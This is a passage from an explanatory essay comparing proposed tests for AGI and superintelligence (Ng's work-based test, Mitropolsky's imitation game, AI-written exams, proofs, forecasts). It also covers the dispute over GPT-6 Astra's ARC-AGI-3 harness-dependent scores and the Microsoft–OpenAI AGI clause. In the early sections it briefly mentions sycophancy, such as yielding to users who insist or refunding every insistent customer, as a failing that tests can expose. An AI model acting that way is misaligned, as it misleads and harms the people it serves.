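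Unlike Turing's original game, this test doesn't penalise a machine for being better than a person. The questioner can ask for a poem, a building plan or a computer program, which would be out of place in a debate. Sycophancy also matters less, because the system isn't facing an opponent who insists that it is wrong.

But the questioner has to recognise the better reply. Suppose that the system's reply is always better, and that the questioner notices this in a share r of cases and guesses in the rest. The questioner will then pick the system's reply this often:

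r + (1 − r) / 2

If r is 60 per cent, even a system that always gave the better reply would score 80 per cent, well short of the 95 per cent standard for superintelligence. To reach that standard, it would need a questioner who recognised the better reply nine times out of ten. But a questioner who guesses every time will pick the system's reply half of the time, so even a very bad system would meet the lower threshold and count as AGI. The organisers could detect such guessing by including some replies they know are poor.

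### Several days of unfamiliar work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" based on work. A judge designs several days of tasks for a remote worker, who may be an AI system or a skilled professional. The worker gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. For example, the worker might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

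The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance. Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. He thinks today's systems may all fail, and that this would usefully reduce the hype about AGI.

Ng's test covers many abilities that a debate leaves out, such as learning from instruction, using software and staying reliable over several days. It would also reveal sycophancy that does practical harm. For example, an operator who argued well would still be bad at the job if they refunded every customer who insisted.

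Testing a system on one randomly chosen job is not enough, though, because a system that can do only 40 per cent of remote jobs would pass 40 per cent of the time. With 20 randomly chosen jobs, it would pass 14 or more less than 1 per cent of the time. But at three days per job, the test would take 60 days of work for the system and another 60 for the people it is compared with.

When a system is better than humans, the test works best for jobs with countable results. If the system solves twice as many callers' problems as the best operator, the judge can see that it is better. But when the job is advising a company on strategy, somebody has to assess the advice, and they may prefer the worse adviser.

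### Imitating another system

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, generalises Turing's game so that AI systems can play it with each other. System B talks to a partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different system, A, that is pretending to be B. At the end, B guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if

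probability that B guesses correctly ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small margin that the organisers choose. A counts as more intelligent if it also recognises B when they swap roles. The idea is that if B notices no difference, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can judge.

No person has to follow the conversation, so AI systems could in principle rank one another even when they are far above human level, as Go programs do. The ranking is consistent only if a system that can imitate a second system can also imitate everything the second system can imitate. Mitropolsky proves this only for a modified test and a restricted class of systems. The questioner must be able to consult another copy of itself, and the systems must sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third system. He was still testing leading models when he published the proposal in March 2026.

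Mitropolsky writes that any two systems are comparable, but this doesn't follow from his definition. Two systems might each have verbal habits that the other can't copy. Each would then detect the other's imitation, so neither would count as at least as intelligent as the other. He suggests letting the imitator talk to a copy of its target first, which would reduce this problem.

If B is a person, the test is much like Turing's. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, GPT-4.5 decisively passed Turing's test in 2025, and this barely made the news. A person could hardly have passed for GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 could have asked them for an instant translation into ten languages. By Mitropolsky's definition, GPT-4.5 would therefore probably have counted as more intelligent than the people in that experiment. Few people would accept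 this. A longer conversation might well have revealed that GPT-4.5 was a machine, and Mitropolsky allows the margin to depend on the conversation's length.

### Exams that the AI writes for people

12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes having the AI write an exam for people. Nobody should be able to answer the questions, not even experts with search engines and other AI models. The AI must have the answers, and people must be able to understand and verify them easily once they see them. The essay concludes that any system able to write such an exam is "obviously" superintelligent.

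Even an ordinary laptop could meet these conditions by multiplying two very large primes and asking people to find the factors, which was Cook's example of a problem whose answer is easy to check. In February 2026, the author therefore added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

The author had tried the idea on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both wrote that they were not superintelligent, and their puzzles mostly relied on information the reader didn't have. One of Gemini's puzzles was to guess a 20-word sentence from the first letter of each word, the sentence's Scrabble score and the sum of the number codes that computers use for its characters. Many other sentences might fit, and Gemini's own doesn't quite, because it counted the capital M at the start as a small letter. The codes add up to 14,016, not the 14,048 specified.

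Claude listed ten words and asked for the rule behind them. When giving the answer, it tested its rule on the first word and found that the rule failed. None of the ten words repeats a letter, so a reader could have found a rule that worked better than Claude's.

Much stronger models have appeared since then, so these failures are weak evidence about current systems. But the fourth condition makes the exam almost unnecessary, because solving a problem that defeats every expert is impressive whoever chose it, as long as people can verify the solution. Letting the AI choose the questions might still reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test. Yampolskiy worried that tests written by people would miss such abilities. The ability could be narrow, though, since a program that could only factor huge numbers would meet all four conditions.

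### Proofs and forecasts

Some AI systems have already produced results that people can check but had not found themselves. For example, mathematicians have long studied the gaps between prime numbers, and for more than a decade their best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, its Astra model then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a result about unusually large gaps between primes, part of which had not changed for more than 80 years.

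OpenAI published both proofs, so mathematicians can check them, but the proofs don't show how much of the work Astra did. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, which could mean that it had the main idea or that it completed a plan people had made. OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning, which should help settle this.

Forecasts cover a wider range of subjects. A system and a group of experts each give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers wait. A common measure is the Brier score:

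Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A system that always gives 90 per cent to whatever it thinks will happen, and is right nine times in ten, scores 0.09. If the experts score 0.16 on the same events, the system is the better forecaster. But some events are close to coin tosses, and on those even a vastly more intelligent system would do hardly any better than a person.

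| Test | What it could reveal that a debate might miss | Does it work above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Turing Test | How good the system's poems, plans and programs are | Only while the questioner can recognise the better reply |
| Turing-AGI Test | Whether it can learn a job and do it reliably for days | Yes, for work with countable results |
| Distinguishability test (Mitropolsky) | Whether it can do what another system does in conversation | Possibly, because the systems judge each other |
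| AI-written exam | Abilities that people have not thought to test | Yes, if people can check the answers |
| Proofs | Whether it can make new discoveries in mathematics | Yes |
| Forecasts | How well it understands what is likely to happen | Yes, but people have to wait |

The tests that work most clearly above human level measure rather narrow abilities. Ng's test is the broadest, but for many jobs it relies on people to judge the quality of the work.

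### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, posted that AGI had arrived. He also said that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, so he had a commercial interest in the claim.

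Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the non-profit ARC Prize. The player is given small turn-based games without instructions, and has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. A debate is a poor test of this ability to learn an unfamiliar task by trying things.

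ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores, one for each harness ARC Prize used. A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model remembers. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The scores also depended on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed.

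| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did far better with the adapter and no effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI published the 99.9 per cent score and said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In July it had criticised the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

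This is a reasonable complaint, because a person who plays a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. The lower score is better for comparing models, though the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do with the right software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

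A near-perfect score may not be unique to Astra. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The developer was testing its own product, but if the result is right, the adapter score is poor evidence that Astra has a kind of intelligence other models lack.

The human baseline also comes from ordinary people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels. It therefore learned the games faster than a typical successful player, but a generally capable system should match a skilled one. However, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the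 public games. Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard harness comes from a different set of games, but it suggests that Astra may do better than the average person even in that harness.

ARC Prize praised the result but said that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

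OpenAI's own figures support Walsh. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, so Astra improved hugely at unfamiliar games but barely improved on the index. Astra also scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, although this was more than twice Sol's score. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is closer to Ng's idea than ARC-AGI-3 is, but each of its tasks is much shorter than a job.

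Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, was impressed but unconvinced by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the main open question was how robust the model's new abilities are. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given early access while sceptics had not. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports him as saying that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, and that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

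Marcus had his own list of ten specific tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would manage them. On the day of the launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. Three days later, he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a separate definition of AGI but now appealed to the bet instead. It adds that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The second criticism is stronger. Marcus named the tasks almost two years before Astra appeared, so he can't have chosen them to exclude it. But if a task is beyond most skilled people, a system that fails it may still be generally capable.

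The dispute continued into early October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers doubted how much the record scores showed. The two sides agreed on most of the results but disagreed about what AGI means and whether success in closed games carries over to other work. A higher score on the same benchmark would not have settled either question.

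### The panel that was supposed to decide

For a time, OpenAI had agreed to let others check a claim like Brockman's. Under an agreement it signed with Microsoft in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI, 2025). Before that, OpenAI alone could decide, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

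The verdict would have been worth a lot of money. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

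The announcement named no panel members and gave no criteria or timetable. Scientific American asked soon afterwards how the experts would decide, and neither company appears to have published an answer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects what is known about the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2024, The Information reported that an earlier contract with Microsoft used a different test, which was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. In February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

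To apply the charter, the panel would have needed something like Ng's test, repeated over many occupations. It could have applied the profit figure largely from financial forecasts, but these would not have shown general capability. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a generally capable system might earn much less if competitors offered equally good ones.

The panel seems to have lost its purpose before it had anything to judge. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing. According to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, journalists asked whether OpenAI was formally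 declaring AGI, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was instead a "mission concept or spiritual concept".
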